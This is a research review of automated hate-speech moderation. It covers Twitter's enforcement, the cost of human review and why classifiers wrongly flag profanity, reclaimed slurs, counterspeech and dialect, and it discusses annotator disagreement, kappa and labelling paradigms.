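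Severity made little difference to whether a tweet stayed online. Of the 60 tweets that called for or threatened violence, 48 were still online, including one that called Muslims pigs and urged people to hunt them.

Twitter seems to have acted more firmly against other kinds of content than against hate. After adjusting for language and for features of the tweet and its author, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. For non-violent hate, the difference was about one point, which could easily be due to chance. But in the four English-speaking country samples, hateful tweets disappeared more often than neutral ones, by about six points.

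Elon Musk bought Twitter between the two measurements and later restored some suspended accounts, which might have made enforcement look weaker than it had been. The researchers found 69 tweets from restored accounts in their data. None was hateful, and leaving them out did not change the results.

Extrapolating from their samples, Tonneau and colleagues estimate that even at a prevalence of 0.29%, users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets in the eight languages that day. Someone reading 200 tweets a day in chronological order would see roughly one hateful tweet every two days on average, or more than one a day in French. These estimates don't cover images or video, and feeds that promote popular posts may show people more hate than chronological feeds do.

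If the rates in the worked example applied to those eight languages, automatic removal would take down about 160,000 hateful tweets and roughly 2 million harmless ones a day, and leave more than 60,000 hateful tweets online. A platform could avoid nearly all of the wrongful removals by taking almost no action, which is close to what Twitter did.

### Ranking posts for human review

A classifier too inaccurate to remove posts automatically can still help moderators find hateful ones. When Tonneau and colleagues sorted tweets by hate score, half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2%. In a million tweets with an average prevalence of hate, the top 3.2% would be 32,000 tweets, about 1,450 of them hateful. Automatically removing all 32,000 would be wrong about 95% of the time, but moderators reading them would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 if they read at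 random.

Finding the remaining hate requires reviewing many more tweets. In *HateDay*, reviewing the top 1% of tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. Reviewing the top 10% would usually catch 70% to 90%, but 40% in Turkish. In English, the top 10% was 5.1 million tweets a day.

The 2026 study simulated a cheaper approach, which aims to reduce how many people see hate rather than to find every hateful post. It works as follows:

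1. The best supervised classifier for the language gives each tweet a hate score.
2. The system multiplies the score by the logarithm of one plus the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. Tweets that nobody has reacted to therefore get a zero.
3. Moderators review tweets from the top of the list until they run out of time. Each handles 100 an hour for eight hours, and three moderators check every tweet, so each position gets through about 267 tweets a day.

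The simulation assumes that moderators remove every hateful tweet they review before it spreads further. Its main result is the share of engagement with hateful tweets that these removals would prevent, with engagement used as a proxy for exposure.

Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement in the first ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of the engagement. Moderators can therefore prevent most of the engagement without finding most of the tweets.

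With the staffing that Twitter reported in 2023, the system would prevent an average of 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets across the six languages with published figures. Most of the benefit would go to English, French and German, with almost none for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderator positions to review roughly 6% of all tweets. This would cost about $400 million a year, or 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Having moderators review 80% of all hateful tweets would cost 16.6% of that revenue.

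| Goal | Three reviewers per tweet, 100 tweets an hour | One reviewer per tweet, 200 tweets an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 7.9% of revenue | 1.3% of revenue |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 16.6% of revenue | 2.8% of revenue |

The cost depends heavily on the assumptions. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a different ranking formula and different wages, the estimated cost of preventing 80% of exposure was 2.9% of revenue. All these figures cover only wages, not management, training or software. But most of the cost comes from languages in which the classifiers work badly. For English alone, preventing 80% of exposure would cost 1.3% of revenue even with three reviewers per tweet.

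Tonneau and colleagues compare the costs with the largest fines regulators can impose, which are 6% of global turnover under the EU's Digital Services Act and 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act. The 7.9% cost falls between the two, but it covers users worldwide. Covering only French and German would cost 0.8%. The researchers conclude that platforms could afford to do much more, which seems right for the languages where classifiers work reasonably well. Whether a platform would find it worthwhile also depends on how likely a large fine is.

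The simulation does not count harmless tweets that moderators remove by mistake, so it estimates how much hate human review could stop but not how many wrongful removals would remain. It also treats a tweet without engagement as harmless. A slur sent in reply to one person may reach its target without getting any likes, and this system would put it at the bottom of the list.

### Newer models and the closure of Perspective

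All of this evidence comes from the text of tweets posted on a single day more than four years ago, under different ownership and rules. Prevalence may have changed since then, and it differs between platforms. Platforms also have information the researchers lacked, such as a user's history, the rest of the conversation and reports from other users, so their private classifiers may do better. Checking only reported posts can also raise precision, because hate is likely to be more common among them. If 10% of reported posts were hateful, the classifier in the worked example would have a precision of 78%, but it would miss any hate that nobody reported.

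GPT-5.1 is the newest model in the study, and OpenAI has released several since. Majumdar and colleagues tested two newer models, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, on random Bluesky posts. Their results imply false-positive rates, across all unsafe content, of no more than about 2% for Gemini and 4% for GPT-5.6, in the same range as the 2.2% in the worked example. Neither model flagged any of the 1,000 posts from verified organisations, but a sample of that size can only rule out rates above about 0.3%, which is 13 times the rate needed for 90% precision at Twitter's prevalence.

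The ranking results depend on Perspective, which was the best classifier in every language. Perspective API is still running in early December 2026, but Google will close it at the end of the month and will not help users move to another system. A platform that wants to rank posts this way will then need another source of scores, and a model that outputs only yes or no can't provide them.

The replacements also have weaknesses. Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers 7 languages compared with Perspective's 18 and tends to treat any profanity as toxic. Offensive posts are already the main source of wrongful flags, so this could make precision worse. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns scores, but the company can change the model behind it without changing its name. Perspective's users had the same problem. After one unannounced update, it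 rated 49% fewer texts in a widely used benchmark as toxic. A threshold a platform set before such a change could produce a very different number of wrongful flags afterwards.

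## Which harmless posts are wrongly flagged, and why?

Most wrongly flagged posts seem to share words with hate speech. Swearing, slurs, quoted abuse and the names of minorities are all common in hateful posts, so a classifier can do well on many tests by reacting to the words alone. The same shortcut makes it miss politely worded hate.

### Swearing at nobody

"The bloody printer has eaten my damn essay again" contains profanity but attacks no person. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how much such language affects whether a model labels a harmless comment toxic. They took comments that human annotators had judged harmless in three public datasets and used GPT-4o-mini to separate those containing insults, slurs or profanity from the rest. They then asked GPT-4o a yes-or-no question about whether each comment was toxic.

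| Dataset | False-positive rate with offensive terms | False-positive rate without |
|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 73% (3,122 of 4,264) | 8% (1,080 of 13,605) |
| SBIC | 36% (2,315 of 6,462) | 7% (1,686 of 23,457) |
| Civil Comments | 49% (674 of 1,381) | 6% (1,589 of 28,619) |

Comments with an offensive term were five to nine times as likely as those without one to be wrongly flagged. The 73% for IsHate is probably too high, because its annotators labelled only hate speech. A plain insult therefore counts as harmless there, even though GPT-4o would be right to call it toxic. The 49% for Civil Comments is fairer because that dataset has labels for toxicity itself, but it still comes from a test of toxicity, not hate speech.

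Comments without offensive terms received 42% of all the wrongful flags, and 70% of those in Civil Comments, because they are much more common than comments with such terms.

Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for a toxicity rating from 1 to 5 and counted only 4 and 5 as flags. On Civil Comments, the rate of wrongful flags fell sharply, to 17% for comments with an offensive term and 0.9% for those without, but the first group was now 19 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The test used only harmless comments, so it doesn't show how much toxicity the stricter threshold would miss.

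Comments with swear words may differ from others in other ways, such as being angrier. To isolate the effect of swearing, *Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, March 2026) changed only the swear words in HateCheck sentences. It tested Perspective, Meta's moderation model Llama Guard 3, and four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Masking the swear words in harmless sentences removed most of the wrongful flags, and adding a swear word to the end of clean, harmless sentences produced many new ones. Llama Guard 3 was the least affected. Some of the new flags may be fair, because an expletive after a sentence about refugees can sound contemptuous.

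Masking also made the models miss more of the hateful sentences that contained profanity, partly because removing the word sometimes removed the hate too.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In this test, adding profanity affected the larger models more. Wang and colleagues compared eleven models on Civil Comments. The larger ones tended to wrongly flag fewer comments, but every model did worse on comments with offensive terms.

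### Twitch's AutoMod

The live-streaming site Twitch gives streamers a tool called AutoMod, which holds back chat messages in categories they choose. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) used private streams to send AutoMod more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets, with all the filters for discrimination and slurs set to maximum. AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful comments and 16% of the harmless ones.

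Vocabulary seems to affect both which hateful comments Twitch's AutoMod misses and which harmless ones it blocks. About 90% of the hateful comments it missed contained no swear words. On DynaHate, a collection of texts written to fool classifiers, it blocked 41% of the harmless comments, and nearly 73% of the blocked ones contained profanity. The test did not include Twitch's separate profanity filter.

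The 73% is only suggestive, because Shukla and colleagues checked the blocked comments for profanity but not the harmless ones that got through. In a more convincing experiment, they took 110 offensive posts that AutoMod had missed and replaced the name of the group with a slur for the same group, and AutoMod then blocked all of them.

Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering context when the intent is clear. To test whether AutoMod follows this rule, the researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. The sentences were designed to be hard, and on two of the four datasets AutoMod blocked only 2% to 3% of the harmless comments, so its false-positive rate depends heavily on what people are talking about.

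Twitch says AutoMod uses machine learning but does not disclose the model, so these results may be weak evidence about large language models. Some messages, most of them containing slurs, disappeared before they reached AutoMod, and Shukla and colleagues infer that Twitch applies a list of banned words first. AutoMod also seems to classify each message separately. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not harmless ones were mixed in. Language models prompted with Twitch's guidelines had better recall and F1 than AutoMod on a sample of the same data. The tests ended in January 2025, and Twitch may have changed the system since.

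### Reclaimed slurs

A lesbian comedian might invite her friends to a show and fondly call them by an old insult for gay women. The same sentence from a stranger might be abuse. A classifier that sees only the text must give both posts the same score, so if the stranger's post is abuse, it will misclassify one of them.

*Policy Over Purpose* tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts, each containing a slur against Black people, gay people or women. Annotators from the community each slur targets judged, by majority vote, that about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense. Nearly all the systems were right less often than a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been. WildGuard, an open moderation model built to check chatbot conversations rather than social media posts, flagged every reclaimed post. The systems did best on the slur against women and worst on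 the slur against Black people, where most of them agreed with the annotators less often than expected by chance.

The posts come from an earlier study by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. They asked the annotators whether they would want each post reported if its author belonged to the group, and again if the author did not. They then compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for the post:

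| Slur against | Average gap if the author is an insider | Average gap if the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Gay people | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Women | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective gave every post containing the slur against Black people a score of 0.40 or higher, which fits the assumption that the author is not Black. Some high scores came from confusion between words. One post about smoking used British slang for cigarettes that is spelled the same as a slur, and Perspective's score was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report the post.

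The annotators in *Policy Over Purpose* often disagreed, even about whether a slur was being reclaimed. Their chance-corrected agreement on that question ranged from −0.03 to 0.21 depending on the slur. Each slur had only six to nine annotators, who saw neither the poster's profile nor the surrounding conversation. Some of the model's errors are therefore cases where it disagreed with a narrow majority, and a different panel might have agreed with it.

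In one attempt to reduce wrongful flags, giving the classifier information about the writer did not help. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system in which a language model estimated, from a tweet and the user's profile, how likely the writer was to be LGBTQ+. The researchers trained a second model on those estimates and combined it with a hate-speech classifier. On Italian and Spanish tweets, the combination did no better than a classifier that used only the text. A platform that adopted this method would also have to guess its users' sexual orientation.

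### Counterspeech and quotation

The writer of the post "Someone painted 'foreigners out' on the bakery last night, and I'm ashamed of this town" mentions a hateful phrase without using it. Philosophers of language have long distinguished use from mention, and Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues applied the distinction to moderation in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024). Earlier researchers had noticed that classifiers flagged quotations, but had not tested whether the failure to distinguish use from mention was the cause.

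They used pairs of texts in which an expert had written a reply to a hateful statement. When they asked GPT-4 whether each text used hateful language or mentioned it, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies. They then asked models whether each text was hate speech:

| System | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.1% | 22.2% |
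| Perspective (identity attack) | 21.1% | 33.3% |

Across this test and a similar one on misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it misread as use, compared with 4.5% of those it read correctly. This suggests that the misreading leads to the flag, although a confusing reply could cause both errors.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged replies to hate more often when they contained quotation marks (28.6%) than when they did not (7.2%). The percentages imply 2 replies out of 7 and 6 out of 83, so this is weak evidence by itself. But the misinformation test showed the same pattern (25% with quotation marks and 9.8% without). Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the original is especially nasty.

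Results from more recent tests vary more. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote 72 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In each pair, one sentence, labelled misogynistic, reports a woman being called a slur, and the other says that calling her that is wrong. Their best simple classifier got both sentences right in 82% of pairs. It wrongly flagged none of the condemnations, so all its errors were missed abuse. A leading language model made no mistakes, but Yadav and Bhardwaj call its result an "author-model ceiling", apparently because it helped to create the test. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how such a model would do on real posts.

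*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) found that MiniMax M3.1 Flash, a current Chinese model, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 HateCheck sentences (16%) that quote hate in order to challenge it. In its rationales, the model described the hateful phrase as a quotation. If those rationales reflect how it reached its verdicts, the model could distinguish quoting hate from expressing it but applied a stricter rule than HateCheck's. The prompt did not rule out this stricter rule, because it did not define hate speech.

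### Naming a group

A classifier might flag the post "The mosque on Mill Road is having an open day, and its Jewish neighbours are bringing cake" if the hateful posts in its training data mention Muslims and Jews more often than the harmless ones do.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. They wrongly flagged content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, as well as counterspeech and reclaimed slurs. They also missed hate expressed in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people.

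Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, found that two early language models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, flagged too many harmless texts in two of three datasets, while GPT-3.5 was more balanced. They suggest that the models overreact to texts that combine a minority group with a sensitive topic, such as a news item about vandals targeting the home of Black women. In the third dataset, where the models did not over-flag, harmless texts rarely had that combination. That fits their explanation, but the datasets differ in other ways too.

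Newer general models seem to do better on plainly harmless text, such as the posts from verified organisations in the Bluesky test. The topic can still have a small effect on the rate of wrongful flags. Wang and colleagues presented 5,000 harmless comments either as something "someone" had said or as a politician's remark in a discussion about politics. The political framing raised GPT-3.5's false-positive rate from 1.0% to 1.9%, and GPT-4's from 0.6% to 0.9%.

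### Changing only the group

To find out what a group's name does by itself, researchers have to keep the rest of the sentence the same. Wang and Song took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, each of which exists in seven versions: for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. In September 2026 they ran them through MiniMax and three other models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Hy4 Preview. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95% on HateCheck as a whole. For each group, Wang and Song calculated an excess error:

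excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − mean error for the other six groups)

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Suppose a model wrongly flags a harmless template only in the versions about Black people and Muslims. For that template, the excess is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 for Black people and 0 − 2/6 = −0.33 for women.

Without this control, GLM looked biased because it wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, its excess for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Most of the difference came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. They accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 wrongful flags on statements about Black people, and the other five are too few to support a firm conclusion. Most of the other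 gaps in false positives also shrank towards zero when the wording was the same.

Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but flagged the same sentence about trans people. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic made no clear difference. In this test, the group named in a sentence affected the verdict mainly by making the models more likely to miss hate against women.

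### What this means for earlier claims of bias

A classifier may have a higher false-positive rate for one group because it reacts to the group's name, or because posts about that group contain more of the language it misjudges. Many comparisons do not separate the two causes. Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of counterspeech about Jewish people and 1.2% of counterspeech about women, which they took as a sign that some groups' names set off the classifier. But replies to antisemitism may repeat harsher phrases than replies to sexism do. When Wang and Song compared the same sentences across groups, MiniMax's errors on quoted hate were about equally common for each group. This doesn't refute the earlier interpretation, because the models differ, but it suggests that the wording of the posts could also explain the gap.

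Fasching and Lelkes also changed only the group's name, and the systems they tested still scored sentences about some groups higher than sentences about others, though most of the test sentences were hateful. Wang and Song tested only 96 harmless templates on four models, which is too few to rule out a smaller effect, or a larger one in other models.

A wrongly flagged user is no better off if the classifier reacted to a slur rather than to the name of a group. Someone who often uses a reclaimed slur, or repeats racist abuse to report it, will have more posts wrongly flagged even if the classifier ignores the group's name completely. But the remedy is different, because training a model to disregard the word "Black" will not stop it from flagging a slur used between friends.

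### Dialect

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that the classifiers of the time flagged African American English too often. An example of the dialect is "My cousin be cracking me up every Sunday", in which "be" marks something that happens regularly. Classifiers learn from labels, so if annotators who don't speak a dialect label harmless posts in it as rude, the classifier is likely to flag similar posts.

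Wang and Song's results do not overturn the 2019 finding of a dialect gap, because their method changed the names of groups and not the dialect. The method would need changes to test dialect, since it keeps the rest of the wording fixed and a dialect consists of wording. Their results do raise a doubt about what causes the gap. Posts in a dialect may also contain more swearing or reclaimed slurs, and comparing flag rates alone cannot show how much of the difference comes from grammar. A better test would be to write the same message in two dialects and ask speakers of both to confirm that the tone matches. The 2019 finding also concerns much older classifiers, so the gap in current language models could be smaller or larger.

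*SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, includes a test of two older classifiers. Both gave their highest toxicity ratings to examples with reclaimed slurs and to some other slang. One of these other terms is praise, meaning roughly "amazing", and the researchers suspect that the classifiers treat it as the misogynistic insult it comes from. One classifier rated gay men's slang the most toxic, and the other rated bisexual women's slang the most toxic.

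## How can precision and recall be measured when people disagree about political speech?

Measuring precision and recall requires a correct label for every post, but people often disagree about how to label political posts. One reader may take "They come here, live off our taxes and laugh at us" as an attack on immigrants, and another as a complaint about welfare policy. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, notes that labelling gets harder when annotators have to distinguish hostility towards a group from criticism of a policy.

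Researchers can choose each label by majority vote, ask trained people to apply a written policy, keep the full range of annotators' opinions, or score the classifier separately against each group of annotators. The same classifier can score very well under one method and poorly under another.

### How the voting rule changes the result

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, the study of one day of Twitter, gives its three annotators' votes for 423 tweets whose final label was hateful. Of these tweets, 169 received one vote for hateful, 151 received two, and 103 received all three.

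Suppose classifier A flags exactly these 423 tweets, while classifier B flags only the 103 unanimous ones. If these were the only candidates for the label "hateful", the results would be:

| Votes needed to count as hateful | Hateful tweets | Precision of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 423 | 100% | 24% |
| Two | 254 | 60% | 41% |
| Three | 103 | 24% | 100% |

A's recall and B's precision are 100% under every rule. Requiring more votes to count a post as hateful cannot raise the precision of a fixed set of flags, because it only removes posts from the hateful category, but recall may rise or fall.

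A simple majority vote would have left out the 169 tweets with one vote. About 40% of these final labels therefore came from discussion among the annotators or from the first author's review.

By the same counts, when one annotator called one of these tweets hateful, a second agreed about 59% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the counts leave out tweets that an annotator called hateful but that were not judged hateful in the review. A classifier with 59% precision against one person's labels might therefore be doing about as well as a human.

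Disagreement among annotators doesn't explain why Twitter left so much hate online, though. Five months later, 20.4% of the tweets that every annotator had labeled hateful were gone, compared with 21.3% of those that only one had labeled hateful.

### What a kappa of 0.50 means

Raw agreement is a poor guide when one label is much more common than the others, because people who label nearly everything "neutral" will agree most of the time by luck. Fleiss' kappa, a measure for any fixed number of annotators per post, corrects for this:

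κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave a post the same label, averaged over all posts. Chance agreement is the share of pairs that would match if annotators assigned labels at random, in the proportions the whole group used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

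Tonneau and colleagues report a kappa of 0.50 for their three labels (hateful, offensive and neutral). Their annotators got halfway from chance agreement to perfect agreement, which is different from agreeing on half the tweets. For a simpler case, suppose two people label 1,000 posts and each calls 10 hateful, but only 5 of those are the same posts. They agree on 990 posts, or 99%. Chance agreement is 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802, so

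κ = (0.99 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49

If one of them were the classifier and the other supplied the reference labels, precision and recall would both be 50%, despite the 99% agreement.

The kappa of 0.50 on Twitter can't be converted directly into a precision figure, because it combines disagreements about what is hateful with disagreements about what is merely offensive. Kappa also varied by language, from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. Perspective's average precision was by far the lowest in Turkish, where the annotators agreed most, so unclear labels cannot explain all of its poor results.

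### Majority vote

Majority voting is inexpensive and cancels out some careless mistakes, but it discards the outvoted opinion. If a post divides people along party lines, a panel of two left-leaning annotators and one right-leaning annotator will produce the left's label. Replacing one of the left-leaning annotators with a right-leaning one would reverse the label.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the disagreement that majority voting hides in HateXplain, where three crowdworkers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, the votes were split only between hateful and offensive. GPT-6 Sol also had most trouble telling hateful posts from offensive ones, so some of its apparent errors may be on posts that people also disagreed about.

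The researchers then trained BERT, an older language model, on the majority labels. It matched the majority label on 80% of the unanimous posts but only 58% of the disputed ones. They conclude that majority voting presents a contested judgement as fact. The gap by itself is weak evidence for this, because they scored the model against the same majority labels. On 29% of the disputed posts, the model agreed with an outvoted annotator, and this was counted as an error.

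The better evidence comes from the words that annotators highlighted as reasons for their choice. In 73% of pairs where one annotator chose hateful and the other chose offensive, at least 30% of the words highlighted by either were highlighted by both. Some pairs marked exactly the same words. They seem to have noticed the same things but set different thresholds for calling something hateful. The dataset has no information about the annotators' backgrounds, so it cannot show whether politics contributed to the disagreement.

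Taking a majority vote among language models instead of people doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, labelled nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US election by majority vote among three models. The best combination of models agreed somewhat more than the best combination of human annotators (0.70 versus 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). But models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake, which a majority vote will then confirm. The prompt's definition of hate speech also included false statements that damage someone's reputation, so a label that is correct under that definition could still be a wrongful flag under most platforms' rules.

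### Opinions or rules?

Much of the confusion about disagreement comes from asking annotators an unclear question. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish descriptive labelling, which asks annotators what they think, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it.

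To show the difference, they divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People given detailed guidelines agreed with each other much more than people asked for their opinions, but a short definition did not increase agreement. People given only the definition also disagreed about much the same posts as those asked for their opinions, so they were probably relying on their own views.

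Descriptive labels show which posts divide people and how users would react to a decision. But measuring opinion on each post accurately takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators from the right population, and most datasets have only a few per post. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 annotators but only 15 texts. It is also hard to tell a sincere minority opinion from a mistake. And since there is no single right label, it is not obvious how to calculate precision and recall.

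Prescriptive labels, which annotators assign by following written guidelines, suit a platform that has to enforce one policy. They make the policy visible, so outsiders can challenge it. When annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work. But no guidelines cover every post, annotators need training, and some personal bias remains. Whoever writes the guidelines also settles contested cases in advance, perhaps without consulting the people affected, so even perfect agreement among annotators doesn't show that the guidelines are good.

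A kappa of 0.20 therefore suggests that the labels may be poor if the annotators were applying a policy, but if they were giving their own opinions, it shows how divided they are. Tonneau and colleagues used a prescriptive method, so their kappa of 0.50 suggests real uncertainty in the labels, though the author's review may have reduced it.

Prescriptive labels are better for counting wrongful flags, because whether a flag is wrongful depends on the policy. Descriptive labels are better for finding out whether the public would accept that policy. Röttger and colleagues argue that many datasets serve neither purpose well, because their creators never decided which question to ask.

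### Who should apply the policy?

Experts usually apply a policy more consistently than other people. In *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026), a study of memes, two experts agreed on whether a meme was intolerant with a kappa of 0.78, while a trained non-expert's kappa was 0.37 with one of them and 0.42 with the other. The experts met to align their interpretations and relabelled the memes they disagreed on, which may explain part of the difference.

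Annotators' expertise can also affect measured error rates. Chance and colleagues cite earlier research in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both groups had been trained. If that pattern holds, replacing amateur labels with expert ones would tend to lower a classifier's measured precision, even if its flags stayed the same.

The labels also have to follow the policy given to the classifier. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, tested two small open models on the same 3,728 HateCheck sentences under each of seven definitions of hate speech. The Llama model's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%, but its false-positive rate ranged from 32% under a definition based on Reddit's policy to 47% under one based on Croatian criminal law. The Qwen model instead had its lowest false-positive rate,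 21%, under the Croatian definition, but it also missed the most hateful sentences under that definition, 18%.

Dragomir kept HateCheck's original labels throughout. The Croatian definition covers public incitement to violence or hatred, but some sentences that HateCheck labels hateful are insults that may not amount to incitement. Some of Qwen's "misses" could therefore be correct under the definition in its prompt. The thesis shows that definitions change what models flag, but not how accurately the models followed each definition.

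### Keeping every label

Researchers can record that, say, three of five annotators called a post hateful, and have a model predict that split instead of a single answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition for systems that learn from disagreement. In one task, systems predicted the distribution of labels for each item, and in the other, they predicted which label a particular annotator chose.

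*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), by one of the entrants, describes how the organisers scored predictions. They scored the predicted distribution of yes-or-no labels by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. If 60% of annotators say hateful and the model predicts 90%, the distance is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6. A prediction of 50% would get 0.2, which is better. For predictions of each annotator's label, they used the share that were wrong.

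Precision can also be calculated as the average share of annotators who supported each flag. For classifier A's 423 flagged tweets, this is (169 × 1/3 + 151 × 2/3 + 103) ÷ 423, or 61%. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but a platform still has to remove a post or leave it up, and the average treats two removals that half the annotators support much like one that they all support.

Training models on the spread of annotators' votes has had mixed results. When Muhumuza and colleagues trained a model on the proportions of votes, its accuracy on disputed posts stayed at 58%. Another version, with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, did slightly worse at 54%. But when it was wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the ordinary model. A platform could use that uncertainty to send disputed posts to human reviewers.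 The accuracy figures are weak evidence of whether these models represented minority opinions, because accuracy was again measured against the majority label.

### A separate score for each side

When annotators from different parties disagree systematically, researchers can calculate precision and recall separately against each party's labels. An average does not show which party's judgements the classifier matches more closely.

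*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) compared how annotators from different political parties labeled responses to LGBTQ+ news, though it measured supportive speech rather than hate. Democrats and Independents agreed with each other more than either group agreed with Republicans. The kappa between LGBTQ+ annotators and others was 0.449, which fell between those two levels, so party affected the labels more than sexual orientation did. The researchers also trained a model on each group's labels. The Democrat and Independent models performed similarly, while the Republican model scored lower on every measure. This could mean that the Republican labels were less consistent, or that their pattern was harder for the model to learn.

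Agreement scores don't always reveal differences between parties. *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) had Democrats, Republicans and Independents label comments about COVID-19 vaccination. When they labeled whom a comment was about, kappa was nearly identical for every pair of parties (0.50 to 0.51), but party had a significant effect on which labels people chose. When they labeled whether a comment expressed regret, kappa varied more across pairs (0.37 to 0.50), but party had no significant effect. Kappa measures how often people match, so it can be similar for every pair even when one party favors a particular label. Researchers therefore also need to report how often each group uses each label.

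Annotators can also misjudge what offends people from other political groups. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Republicans, Democrats and Independents said whether a political comment offended them, then predicted whether it would offend people from the other groups. Comparing these predictions with those groups' own answers shows how well a reviewer from one group can judge what offends another. A platform whose reviewers mostly share one political outlook has to rely on such predictions.

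Separate scores for each group also have problems. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) argues that political judgement depends on political and social identity together, so dividing people by party or race alone misses part of the pattern. But dividing them by both quickly leaves very few annotators in each group. Members of the same group also disagree, as the low agreement about reclaimed slurs within the targeted communities showed, so one Republican or one gay annotator can't represent all the others.

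### Paired sentences

The method of changing only the group named in a sentence also works for political parties. If the policy treats both parties alike, the method needs no reference labels, so annotators don't have to agree on which sentences are hateful. Suppose a researcher writes 100 hostile sentences, each in one version about Democrats and another about Republicans. The classifier flags both versions of 60 sentences, neither version of 20, only the Democratic version of 15 and only the Republican version of 5. It has treated 20 pairs inconsistently and flagged attacks on Democrats more readily.

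But paired tests don't measure accuracy. If the policy doesn't protect political parties, all 60 matching flags are wrongful, even though the classifier was even-handed. A classifier that flags everything would also pass the test.

Swapping a name can also change the meaning. "Keep them away from the nuclear codes" might sound like a joke about one politician and a serious warning about another. Finally, paired tests miss differences in how people write. If one side swears more, more of its posts can be wrongly flagged even if the classifier treats both posts in every pair the same.

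### Functional tests

Functional tests check a classifier's specific skills with short texts written for the purpose. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created the best-known set, *HateCheck*, and chose the skills by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of its 29 tests contain different expressions of hate, such as threats or deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants" in contrast to "I hate immigrants".

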